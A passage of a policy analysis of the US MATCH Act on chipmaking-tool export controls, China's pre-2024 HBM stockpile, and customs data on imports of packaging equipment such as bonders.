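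The table compares two US House of Representatives texts, the bill as introduced (*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026) and the replacement offered to the committee (*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

| | Introduced bill | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a key tool | No "country of concern", such as China, makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's when the bill becomes law | The same comparison, with no fixed date |
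| Tools included automatically | Tools that already need a licence; all immersion scanners, via etchers and via deposition tools; some other etching and deposition tools | Everything in 3B001 and 3B002; some scanners in 3B993; parts and tools for making equipment under strict licensing |
| Tools included unless officials object | Everything in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 | None |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
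| Licence policy | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at key plants | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |

The substitute calls these tools "key chokepoint" equipment. Its test has no fixed date, so a type of machine could stop qualifying once Chinese companies made good enough versions. That type would have stayed on the list under the bill as introduced.

Representative Baumgartner, who offered the substitute, proposed another version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) compares Chinese tools with those sold by the United States and allied supplier countries, rather than with the market leader's. Suppose a Chinese thermocompression bonder matched a mid-range machine from Singapore but not Hanmi's best. Thermocompression bonders would still pass the April test,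 but under the June wording a toolmaker could argue that China already had a comparable product.

The introduced bill and the substitute extend US jurisdiction in similar ways. If the Dutch government kept approving sales of a key tool to China, BIS could claim jurisdiction over the tool because it contained chips made with American technology, or leave it outside US jurisdiction but forbid American companies to supply parts for it. The substitute adds other options, including ending the exemptions that allied exporters now have. It also lets the United States lift its controls on a country that adopts equivalent ones, and requires it to restore them if the country later weakens its own.

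All three House versions expire five years after becoming law, so ChinaTalk goes too far in describing the resulting controls as nearly permanent. It bases that description on the fact that a future president could not remove them alone.

By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one or published the final text.

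Eastland's sources said the MATCH Act had changed little, except that foreign companies would now need US permission to service restricted tools rather than being banned from doing so. The April substitute had already moved toward requiring permission. The Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that allies would have eight months to comply, which matches the substitute's 240 days. The final bill therefore probably resembles the later House versions more than the bill as introduced.

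### Would the bill cover packaging tools?

None of the three House versions names bonders, grinders, dicing saws or moulding presses. The introduced bill does name etching and deposition tools for through-silicon vias, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". It would therefore have covered the slower via etchers that need no country-wide licence today, the tools that line vias, and probably the copper plating tools that fill them.

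The substitute drops those words but still covers the fast via etcher and the reveal etcher, because both are in 3B001. Allies would have to control these machines too, which would close the gap that the US exemptions opened for Japanese and Dutch exporters. The licence policy for fast via etchers would also become stricter, with a presumption of denial replacing the case-by-case review that some Chinese packaging companies can now get.

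The introduced bill might have covered bonders by accident. It includes all chipmaking equipment that needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern", and its countries of concern include North Korea and Cuba. The United States requires a licence to send almost anything to either country, so the clause, read literally, could cover every bonder and moulding press under US jurisdiction. The sponsors presumably meant only tools that need a licence for China. The substitute narrowed this clause to parts and tools used in making controlled equipment, and the June version removed it.

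US officials could still add bonders under the general test, which requires that the United States could bring the tool under its export rules and that no country of concern makes a comparable tool in high volume. A tool meets the first condition if it contains even one chip made with American technology. Thermocompression and hybrid bonders probably meet both conditions, since much of China's packaging equipment is still in early validation. Advanced grinders may also qualify.

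But adding them would be up to officials. The bill doesn't define "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", so BIS could decide that the term excludes assembly machines. The substitute suggests several items for review, including lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place. Officials would apparently have to explain to Congress why they left any of these off the list, but they would not have to explain leaving off bonders.

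Counting bonders as key tools would put more countries under pressure. The bill defines an allied supplier country as one that makes key tools, so ASMPT's bonders alone would qualify Singapore.

The bill's rules on Chinese plants would probably affect bonders more than its list of tools would. At a key plant, the controls apply to every item the United States can bring under its rules, chokepoint or not. The substitute counts all of CXMT's facilities as key plants, including any separate packaging building. If South Korea counted as a supplier country and did not act by the deadline, the United States would have to prohibit Hanmi from selling bonders to CXMT. It would also have to prohibit DISCO from selling CXMT a grinder if Japan did not act.

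Servicing a bonder at CXMT would also require a licence. This could matter quickly, as Hanmi's dispute with SK hynix showed.

The effect on independent packaging companies is less clear. The introduced bill covers plants "manufacturing at the direction of" Huawei, which might include a Tongfu plant that packages Huawei's chips. The substitute drops that phrase but covers any Chinese-owned plant in China "engaged in the production of" advanced-node chips. In US export rules, production normally includes assembly, and the bill does not repeat the back-end exclusion. BIS could therefore treat a company that packages advanced chips as a key plant, although it would probably keep its existing exclusion.

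The MATCH Act could thus stop CXMT from buying foreign bonders while leaving many of its potential packaging partners free to buy them.

### Harm to phones, cars and ordinary memory

One objection to the bill is that the machines it would restrict also make chips for ordinary products. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. The Hindustan Times argues that China could not expand this production without new deep ultraviolet scanners, the bill's main target. It adds that production of older types of memory would suffer too, just as buyers are counting on new Chinese supply to bring prices down.

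Supporters of the bill reply that companies such as CXMT and Hua Hong may buy equipment for older facilities and later move it to advanced ones, Broadband Breakfast reports. The bill therefore restricts whole companies instead of individual plants, though it exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as SK hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi.

The bill's critics have the stronger argument about scanners, at least on the likely cost. Restrictions broad enough to stop companies from moving machines between plants will also stop some harmless production. People may decide that slower Chinese progress in AI is worth more expensive car chips, but the bill's supporters should account for that cost.

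The objection about memory prices is weak for bonders but stronger for grinders. Most ordinary DRAM doesn't need a thermocompression bonder, so a control on bonders alone would leave CXMT free to make memory for phones and PCs, and might lead it to make more. Losing access to scanners would limit both ordinary DRAM and HBM, because CXMT makes them on the same front-end machines. Someone worried about memory prices should therefore prefer a control on bonders to one on scanners.

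### Lost sales and research budgets

American toolmakers have long complained that US controls cause them to lose Chinese customers to foreign rivals. The MATCH Act is partly a response to this complaint. The bill's substitute text bars officials from extending the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to allied companies. It also states that nothing in it directs officials to adopt controls that allied countries do not match in practice.

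The industry still dislikes the MATCH Act. A July article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026) described significant opposition among technology companies to the act and two related chip bills, though each bill had different opponents. Equal restrictions protect American companies from losing sales to Tokyo Electron, but they don't replace the lost Chinese revenue.

Few American companies sell bonders, so a control on these machines would mostly shift business among allies. If South Korea restricted Hanmi alone, CXMT could turn to ASMPT in Singapore or Shinkawa in Japan. Each of these governments therefore has a good reason to refuse to act first, but the objection is weak against a joint control, because only a handful of countries would need to take part.

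Toolmakers also say that sales in China pay for the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors. ASML has the most to lose in absolute terms. In 2025 it earned about €10.8 billion in China, or 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce total revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), which is based on reporting by Politico. Based on 2025 revenue, that would be a loss of €4.6 to €4.9 billion.

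That estimate is for a full ban, and the latest version of the bill reportedly requires only permission. ASML's dependence on China is also falling. China accounted for 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. IO+ reports that CXMT and the Chinese NAND maker YMTC had bought enough scanners for three years of expansion, so some of the earlier sales were probably temporary.

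The argument that lost sales would reduce research spending still has some merit for the industry as a whole. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China for a larger share of revenue than ASML does, and a company that loses a fifth of its sales may well spend less on developing new machines. But chipmakers elsewhere could make up part of the lost sales, and companies have a strong incentive to give governments a high estimate of their losses.

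Toolmakers have much less revenue at stake in packaging equipment. By Yole Group's figures, worldwide sales of thermocompression and hybrid bonders in 2025 were less than a tenth of what ASML earned in China alone. The largest HBM makers are outside China and would still need better bonders. But a specialist such as Hanmi could suffer more than a large company with many products, and its government might reasonably ask who would compensate the company.

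### Faster Chinese replacement

The Dutch government fears that the bill would speed up China's development of its own chipmaking tools. This is probably the most important objection, because a control that creates a strong Chinese competitor could defeat its own purpose. Jack Whitney and co-authors at CSIS applied the argument to advanced packaging in October 2024, two months before the United States restricted HBM.

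Later evidence gives the argument some support. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. Chinese factories now have more reason to try local machines because foreign suppliers might lose permission to sell or repair theirs.

But this doesn't show how much export controls contributed to the rise. China was already subsidising its toolmakers before October 2022, and they might have gained customers anyway. Foreign companies still had nearly three-quarters of the market after four years of controls. Market share is also a poor measure of quality. The Hindustan Times reports that when Chinese manufacturers use older lithography tools to make advanced chips, only about 40% of the chips work, compared with the usual 80%. David Dai of Bernstein thinks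 these manufacturers can't shrink their chips further with the tools they have.

Chinese companies could generally buy foreign bonders for chip packaging without a US licence throughout this period, yet China's largest toolmakers have been entering hybrid bonding through acquisitions. This suggests that controls on a tool are not the main reason China develops its own version.

One explanation, suggested by analysts Hsiao quotes, is that controls on front-end tools made packaging more valuable. This supports a broad version of the replacement argument, that controls push effort toward whatever is still possible. It weakens the narrower claim that leaving bonders off the control list will keep China dependent on foreign suppliers.

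A new control would probably still speed up the replacement of foreign bonders by giving Chinese bonder makers guaranteed customers. The benefit would be a few years in which CXMT had worse machines. The value of those years depends on how quickly Chinese bonders improve, and there is little public evidence on that.

Servicing bans carry a different risk. According to IO+, yields at Chinese plants would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. But a lithography specialist quoted by the Hindustan Times under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein expects that a ban would send ASML's machines to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company that could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and study their data. A licence requirement would reduce this risk if officials let ASML continue some of the work.

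### Reach into allied law

The Dutch government also objects to the bill applying outside the United States, regardless of its effect on China. Its foreign ministry called those provisions "unacceptable", according to IO+, and the prime minister and trade minister raised their concerns in Washington. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters during a visit to China that the most important thing was that Congress not pass the bill. Nieuws.nl's *Berendsen bespreekt mogelijke nieuwe VS-restricties ASML in China* also reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised parliament that the government would do "everything" to stop it.

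These statements concern ASML, not Besi or hybrid bonding. The Dutch government prefers to judge each export separately and to coordinate controls voluntarily with other countries. It may also worry about Chinese retaliation, since analysts warn that Beijing could act against European companies.

Defenders of the bill can point out that it lets allies keep control of their own licensing by using "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect." The Netherlands could in theory continue its case-by-case reviews if it refused the same sales as Washington.

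Under the bill, US officials would decide whether Dutch controls were close enough to their own, and they would have to consider how an ally administers its licences as well as what its law says. If the Dutch government approved too many sales, the United States would have to bring back its own controls. The Netherlands could choose its own procedure only if it led to results the United States accepted, so its complaint about sovereignty is accurate.

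These objections don't settle whether the bill is wrong. If one supplier country can undo a control that all the others accept, each has some claim to a say in what the others sell. But the American case would be stronger if Washington applied the same standard to its own companies. IO+ notes the complaint that the United States wanted to stop sales of Dutch scanners while still letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Another bill attached to the defence package would reduce this inconsistency by blocking sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

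South Korea has been less openly hostile to US controls. The MATCH Act might change that, because it could restrict Hanmi's sales to CXMT even if South Korea had never put bonders on its own export control list.

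## How much high-bandwidth memory did China stockpile?

Chinese companies had time to buy HBM in 2024 before exporters had to comply with a new US rule. By the most widely used estimate, they acquired about 13 million stacks, more than half of them in the last month before the deadline. After packaging losses, that would be enough for roughly a million of Huawei's best accelerators of the time. The estimate rests on one research firm's data, and nobody seems to have confirmed it independently. The MATCH Act's slow progress through Congress has given Chinese companies a similar opportunity to buy machines that they may later be unable to get.

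### The buying period

The first press report came on 11 June 2024. AJOT's *US weighs more limits on China’s access to chips needed for AI*, a Bloomberg story mainly about a new type of transistor, mentioned "early-stage conversations" about limiting HBM exports. Its sources did not know whether a rule would follow. Seven weeks later, Bloomberg reported in *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China’s access to AI memory chips* (2024) that the rule would cover HBM2 and everything newer, and could come as soon as late August.

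The rule came on 2 December, so buyers had three months more than they might have expected. AI Frontiers counts nine months of official signals before the rule, which seems too many if the discussions were still at an early stage in June. But Chinese companies hardly needed a precise warning, since the United States had already restricted AI chips twice. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported on 6 August, in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, that Huawei, Baidu and various startups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early that year. Tencent and satellite manufacturers were buying it too. One source said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, two generations behind the best memory on sale.

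Samsung had spare HBM. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say it sold to China because it had failed to get into the supply chain for Western accelerators. SK hynix had sold all its HBM for 2024 and nearly all for 2025. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China after Beijing banned Micron's chips from critical infrastructure in 2023.

Most Chinese companies could lawfully buy any HBM stack, even HBM3E, without a US licence until 31 December 2024, when exporters had to start complying with the HBM controls. Other parts of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, such as new guidance on suspicious orders, had applied since 2 December.

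Samsung would probably have needed a licence to sell HBM directly to Huawei, because the restrictions that cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 also covered other foreign chips made with American technology. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that Huawei had ample time to buy HBM legally, but that it may also have used shell companies. Patel and his co-authors write that Samsung's Chinese customers passed HBM on to Huawei. Some of the stockpile was therefore probably unlawful even before the new rule.

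### Where the 13 million figure comes from

The estimate by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis has three parts:

| Source of the stacks | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Samsung, between the announcement and the compliance date | 7.0 |
| Samsung, at other times | 4.4 |
| Other suppliers and routes | 1.6 |
| Total | 13.0 |

The 7 million figure is the most surprising. If a wafer yields about 35 finished stacks, as in an earlier example, Samsung would have needed 200,000 wafers to make that many. For comparison, CXMT's total DRAM capacity in 2025 was only a little over 250,000 wafers a month. Samsung almost certainly did not make that much HBM for China in four weeks, so it must have shipped stacks it had already made. The period may also have been longer than a month, because the same article says Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter".

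Later publications mostly repeat this estimate rather than test it. AI Frontiers divides the total into 7 million stacks from the last month, probably worth over $1 billion, and 6 million from before the announcement. It attributes all 6 million earlier stacks to Samsung, although Samsung directly supplied only 4.4 million outside the last month, according to the original figures. The research institute Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks in its 2026 study of Huawei's chip production.

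Separately, CSIS cited industry sources in March 2025 who said that Huawei had enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a full year of planned production. Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators that year, which would have taken around 8 million stacks if a quarter of the packages failed. The sources' account is therefore consistent with a stockpile of 13 million stacks, but also with a considerably smaller one.

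### Supply after the rule

Some HBM kept reaching China after December 2024. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had Samsung HBM attached. Because the companies' revenues returned to normal, Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped after they exposed it.

Epoch AI uses the same revenues to estimate how much HBM was smuggled. It counts all revenue above the companies' usual level as sales of smuggled HBM and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. By this estimate, enough memory was smuggled in 2025 for about 150,000 of Huawei's accelerators. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and a company's revenue can indeed rise for many other reasons.

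Epoch AI may also be counting some memory twice. It assumes that China had all 13 million stacks before the controls, then adds the smuggled memory. But the 13 million includes stacks shipped by unspecified "methods of shipment", which could be the same smuggling.

By late 2026 smugglers were reportedly still sending HBM to China attached to cheap processors. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens and then pull off the memory stacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*. Heating a package too quickly or too slowly can crack the memory. IBTimes UK could not verify the account.

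### From stacks to accelerators

Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has 128 GB of memory in eight stacks of 16 GB. At eight stacks each, 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million accelerators, the figure that both SemiAnalysis and AI Frontiers use.

That figure assumes every package works. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, and the memory in a failed package is usually lost. The stockpile would then be enough for 13 million ÷ 8 × 0.75, or about 1.22 million working accelerators. The table changes one assumption at a time.

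| Assumption | Working accelerators |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks, eight per chip, 75% of packages work | 1.22 million |
| All packages work | 1.63 million |
| 80% of packages work | 1.30 million |
| 70% of packages work | 1.14 million |
| Only the 11.4 million stacks directly from Samsung | 1.07 million |
| Huawei gets 80% of the stacks | 0.98 million |
| Samsung's last-month shipments were half as large | 0.89 million |
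| Four stacks per chip, as in the weaker Ascend 910B | 2.44 million |

The size of Samsung's last shipments matters at least as much as the packaging yield, which has received the most attention. Estimates of the number of chips also need to specify the model, because the 910B needs half as much memory as the 910C.

Huawei's stock of processors was about the same size. By SemiAnalysis's count, it had obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC. Each 910C uses two, so that was enough for about 1.45 million accelerators before packaging losses. The Chinese foundry SMIC could make more dies when these ran out, but no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

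### Did the stock run out?

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that China would run short of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Epoch AI thinks Huawei still had some at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks and that 80% of packages worked, which would be enough for 1.04 million 910C chips. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used as much memory as 760,000 of those chips, which would leave enough for 280,000 more.

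This remainder is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so small errors change it a lot. If 70% of packages worked instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 accelerators. If China had bought 10 million stacks instead of 13 million, the remainder would be enough for only 40,000.

The earlier date is also plausible. SemiAnalysis's production figures for all of 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei used about 10.5 million stacks, if a quarter of the packages failed. The stockpile would then have been empty by the end of 2025 if other Chinese companies had used the remaining fifth.

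Huawei's products in 2026 suggest a shortage. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million accelerators that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but half of them probably contain no HBM:

| Accelerator | Likely memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower DRAM without HBM's stacking, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old foreign stock, including stacks saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
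| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth. Huawei designed it for processing prompts, which needs less bandwidth than generating answers. Epoch AI infers that it has no HBM, partly from a purported photograph in which the memory seems too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei may have chosen this design for reasons other than a shortage, since Nvidia also sells a chip with similar speed and bandwidth that uses graphics memory. But Huawei would have had less reason to make half its accelerators this way if it still had millions of spare stacks.

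SemiAnalysis had forecast that Huawei could not make a million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM. That forecast now looks too low because Huawei found a way to use other memory. SemiAnalysis's forecast for Chinese HBM looks more accurate. It expected CXMT to supply enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000.

The 950DT is weaker evidence about the stockpile. Huawei planned it for the last quarter of 2026, well after the 950PR, which suggests that it had to wait for modern HBM. But the chip needs faster stacks of at least 24 GB, so even a large stockpile of old 16 GB HBM2E would not have helped.

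Prices have the same problem, because the high prices that brokers reported were for HBM3E, a newer product than most of the stockpile. China's 2025 request that Washington relax its HBM controls is more informative. Patel and colleagues point out that Beijing did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography tools, which suggests that memory was its most urgent problem.

Huawei had probably used most of the foreign stock by the end of 2025 and nearly all of it by the end of 2026. No public inventory exists to check this against.

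### What the advance notice cost

If BIS had required companies to comply with the HBM rule on 2 December, and the 7 million stacks had never left South Korea, China would have had 6 million. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei's share would have been enough for 480,000 910Cs. Huawei actually used enough for 760,000 by the end of 2025, so it would have run out during that year. This estimate overstates the effect if some of the 7 million stacks had already left in October or November, or if Samsung would have shipped sooner to meet an earlier deadline.

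The months of press reports also did damage by giving advance notice. CSIS compares the government to an army that debates whether to launch a surprise attack and compromises by "attacking without the surprise". AI Frontiers recommends giving as little notice as possible in future, even if that means acting before every ally has agreed.

A surprise rule would have been harder for South Korea to accept. Consultation also helps BIS catch mistakes. In 2024 industry experts told BIS that its first draft of a rule on new transistors was too broad, AJOT reports. BIS set its DRAM thresholds wrongly in December even after months of preparation, and it might make more such errors if it worked in secret.

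These arguments justify some delay before a rule is published, but not the four weeks after it. The text was final by 2 December, so consultation could no longer improve it. Companies did need time to check their orders, but BIS could have limited each buyer during those weeks to its average monthly purchases from the year before, so that factories could keep running but nobody could buy a year's supply.

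### Why a treaty would need an opening declaration

Governments would take months or years to negotiate a treaty and more time to ratify it, and any of them could buy HBM in the meantime. If the treaty counted only new production and sales, the party that had bought the most beforehand would have an advantage that the others could not measure.

Each party would therefore have to declare the stacks it held on a particular date, by capacity and generation, including those already inside accelerators. Inspectors could then track later production, trade and use, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium.

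Without an opening figure for the stockpile, inspectors who found 430,000 new 910Cs in 2026 could not tell whether the memory came from old purchases, smuggling or an undeclared factory. A country could also understate its stockpile. If it had 2.8 million spare stacks, Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei at the start of 2026, but declared only 2 million, the hidden 800,000 would be enough for 80,000 accelerators at an 80% packaging yield.

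HBM stockpiles are easier to check than stockpiles of many other goods because so few companies make HBM. Those companies should know how many stacks they shipped and to whom, so inspectors could compare a country's declaration with their records. Resellers and shell companies would make it harder to find out who held the stacks, but the makers' totals would still limit how many there could be. Negotiators could also use the records to set a declaration date that fell before the talks became public, so that each party had to account for anything it bought during the talks.

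## What do trade statistics show about packaging equipment?

Chinese companies rushed to buy HBM before the December 2024 rule, but they don't seem to have done the same with packaging equipment. China's imports of it grew only about 4% in the first ten months of 2025. But customs statistics combine the bonders that stack HBM with much cheaper machines for ordinary chips, so China could have bought dozens of advanced bonders without visibly changing the total.

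### How customs codes classify the tools

Most customs authorities use the same six-digit codes for traded goods. Heading 8486 covers machines for making wafers, chips and flat panel displays. Within it, according to the UN Statistics Division's *HS, 2017*, code 8486.40 covers machines for assembling chips, machines for making or repairing lithography masks, and machines for lifting, handling, loading or unloading items.

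A hybrid bonder therefore has the same six-digit code as a wafer-handling robot or a wire bonder, which connects a die to its package with thin gold or copper wires. Most ordinary chips need wire bonders, but HBM stacks do not.

Other packaging tools fall under other codes. The table lists the likely code for each, but the actual code may depend on what a customs officer decides is the machine's main purpose.

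| Tool | Likely code | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Thermocompression, hybrid and flip-chip bonders; moulding presses | 8486.40 | Wire bonders, mask equipment, handling robots |
| Via etchers, deposition and plating tools | 8486.20 | Nearly all front-end equipment |
| Temporary bonders | 8486.20 or 8486.40 | As above |
| Grinders and dicing saws | 8486.10 or 8486.20 | Machines for making blank wafers; front-end equipment |
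| Memory testers | 9030.82 | Testers for other chips |
| Optical inspection tools | 9031.41 | Inspection tools for wafers and masks |
| Spare parts | 8486.90 | Parts for every machine in the heading |

Countries can add their own digits to the six-digit code. The US code for assembly machines, 8486.40.0020, includes wire bonders, according to Wove's *For assembling semiconductor devices or electronic integrated circuits*. The Netherlands uses the EU's tariff codes, which do not divide 8486.40 any further. Japan, South Korea and Singapore also use longer codes, but these may divide the machines differently, so a comparison of all the suppliers has to use the six-digit code.

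Chinese data are more useful because they separate wire bonders from other assembly equipment. Thermocompression and hybrid bonders probably fall under 8486.40.29, a code for "other" machines that assemble and package chips. Chinese customs records the number and weight of machines under this code, according to Treayo's *What is the China import tariff for HS 84864029*.

### Imports since 2021

Researchers count different trade codes, so their published figures do not form a single series. TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) gives China's imports of chipmaking equipment as $47.1 billion in 2024. *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), from the Washington think tank Silverado, gives $51.1 billion for 2025, up 4%, which implies about $49.1 billion for 2024.

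The next table compares packaging equipment with front-end equipment. The packaging figures for 2022 and 2023 come from OEC's trade statistics page *848640 (Harmonized System 2007 for 6-digit)*, and the front-end figure for 2022 comes from OEC's *848620 (Harmonized System 2007 for 6-digit)*. The 2025 figures come from Bank of America's tracker of China's equipment imports for October 2025, and the 2024 figures are implied by the tracker's growth rates. The 2026 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026).

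| Period | Packaging equipment | Front-end equipment | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | World trade of $11.1 billion | Chinese imports of $18.3 billion | First US equipment list, October |
| 2023 | World trade of $10.5 billion; Chinese imports of $3.34 billion | Sharp rise in Chinese lithography imports | Japanese list, July; Dutch list, September; second US list, November |
| January–October 2024 | Chinese imports of about $3.6 billion | Chinese imports of about $30.1 billion | HBM rule followed in December |
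| January–October 2025 | Chinese imports of $3.7 billion, up 4% | Chinese imports of $32.2 billion, up 7% | Dutch additions, April; Affiliates Rule, September |
| January–April 2026 | Chinese imports of wire bonders up 93% by number | Chinese imports down 13% by value | MATCH Act introduced, April |

The bank's packaging category may not match code 8486.40 exactly, so the growth between 2023 and 2024 could partly come from a change of definition. But in both 2024 and 2025, China spent more than eight times as much on imported front-end equipment as on imported packaging equipment. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, an earlier Silverado chart, shows the ten largest Chinese tariff lines for equipment in 2023, and none has a description that mentions bonders.

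Figures for individual supplier countries usually cover all chipmaking equipment. The figures for Singapore, Malaysia and the United States come from KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, which reports a Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data. The South Korean figures are less reliable because they come from a Korean press report reposted in an internet forum thread, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*.

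| Supplier | Earlier sales to China | Latest sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $14.3 billion in 2024 | $6.4 billion in the first half of 2025, down 2.9% |
| Netherlands | $1.7 billion in January–August 2022 | $3.2 billion in January–August 2023, up 96% |
| Singapore | About $4.9 billion in 2024 | $5.7 billion in 2025 |
| Malaysia | Less than $1.7 billion in 2024 | $3.4 billion in 2025 |
| United States | About $3 billion in 2024 | About $2 billion in 2025 |
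| South Korea | $2.26 billion in 2021 | $963 million in January–October 2025, down 17.8% |

Singapore was the largest exporter of goods under code 8486.40 in 2023, with $3.16 billion, followed by Japan with $1.74 billion. China came third with $1.17 billion, ahead of South Korea and Malaysia with about $0.8 billion each. The Netherlands was not in the top five, even though Besi is Dutch, partly because Besi assembles many of its machines in Malaysia.

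### Did China buy early?

China bought some front-end equipment early. A report to the US Congress, described by the Taipei Times (2023), concluded that China had stockpiled machines between the first US controls and the Japanese and Dutch controls of 2023. Its imports of this equipment from the Netherlands almost doubled in the first eight months of that year.

The buying continued in 2024. McGuire (2025) told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion scanners that year, 70% of all those ASML sold, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The increase is large enough to make stockpiling a convincing explanation, though China might have bought many of the scanners anyway for its new plants.

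Packaging equipment shows no comparable increase. China imported $3.86 billion of goods under heading 8486 in November 2024, the month before the HBM rule, according to OEC. That was about average for the year, since TrendForce's 2024 total works out to $3.9 billion a month.

Equipment can take months to arrive, however. SemiAnalysis says that delivery and installation can begin 6 to 18 months before a new production line starts up. A company that ordered bonders after the press first reported on an HBM rule in June 2024 might have received them in 2025. But packaging imports grew more slowly than front-end imports in the first ten months of 2025, so a large rush is unlikely.

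Figures for a single month can be misleading. *China Semicap Imports Tracker* (2025), the September edition of Bank of America's report, found that China's equipment imports rose 68% that month to $7.1 billion, which on its own might suggest a rush to buy. In October they fell 36%, and imports of "mounting and bonding" machines fell 44%. The long public holiday at the start of October may have contributed to these falls, and "mounting and bonding" imports were still 12% higher than a year earlier.

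SemiAnalysis found that China imported 108% more wire bonders in March 2026 than a year before, just before members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act. It attributes the increase to Chinese companies building capacity for ordinary packaging while the large packaging companies ASE and Amkor concentrate on advanced work. This explanation is more convincing than stockpiling ahead of the bill, because the bill mainly targeted front-end machines, and imports of those fell. In April, China's lithography imports were lower than in any month since 2019.

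Yole Group's *Semiconductor Back End Equipment Market Monitor* reports that worldwide sales of thermocompression bonders "paused" in the first quarter of 2026, while sales of hybrid bonders and ball bonders, a type of wire bonder, increased. China could still have bought a larger share of the thermocompression bonders sold. Data up to April cannot show whether companies ordered more after the MATCH Act began moving through Congress.

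### Do toolmakers' accounts agree?

Toolmakers' revenue is a useful check on customs data because it doesn't depend on where a machine was shipped from. The three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years, according to TrendForce, but Chinese customs recorded about $2 billion of equipment arriving directly from the United States. Much of the difference probably comes from machines shipped from the toolmakers' factories in other countries, such as those Applied Materials and KLA have in Singapore.

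Revenue can also include servicing and software, which customs data on machines leave out. Financial years do not always match calendar years, and a company may record a sale months after the machine crosses the border. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about $17 billion.

The same problem affects bonders, because an increase in Chinese imports from Malaysia could mean more hybrid bonders from Besi or more front-end tools from an American company's factory. The total from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025, but Nikkei Asia links this mainly to American toolmakers.

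The clearest recent figures from a packaging toolmaker are Kulicke & Soffa's. SemiAnalysis (2026) reported in May that more than 90% of the capacity of the company's equipment in China was in use, and that the company expected its Chinese business to grow by 15% to 20% from the first half of the year to the second. These figures agree with the customs data on wire bonders but are weak evidence about HBM, since Kulicke & Soffa is best known for wire bonders and also sells thermocompression bonders for logic chips.

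Other companies' accounts are even harder to match with a customs code. Disco sells saws and grinders, along with replacement blades and wheels for them. ASMPT makes machines for assembling circuit boards as well as bonders. Besi sells several kinds of die-attach machine, including hybrid bonders. Each company's total revenue from China could rise without any increase in its sales of equipment for HBM.

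Hanmi would be the best company to check because thermocompression bonders are its main product. South Korea's equipment exports to China fell in 2025, which does not suggest a rush, but Hanmi is only one of many exporters and its sales could have risen. TechInsights' *Quarterly Assembly Packaging Equipment Regional Sales* (2025) breaks down sales by company and region, including China, so its subscribers can make a better comparison than the public can.

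### From import value to a number of bonders

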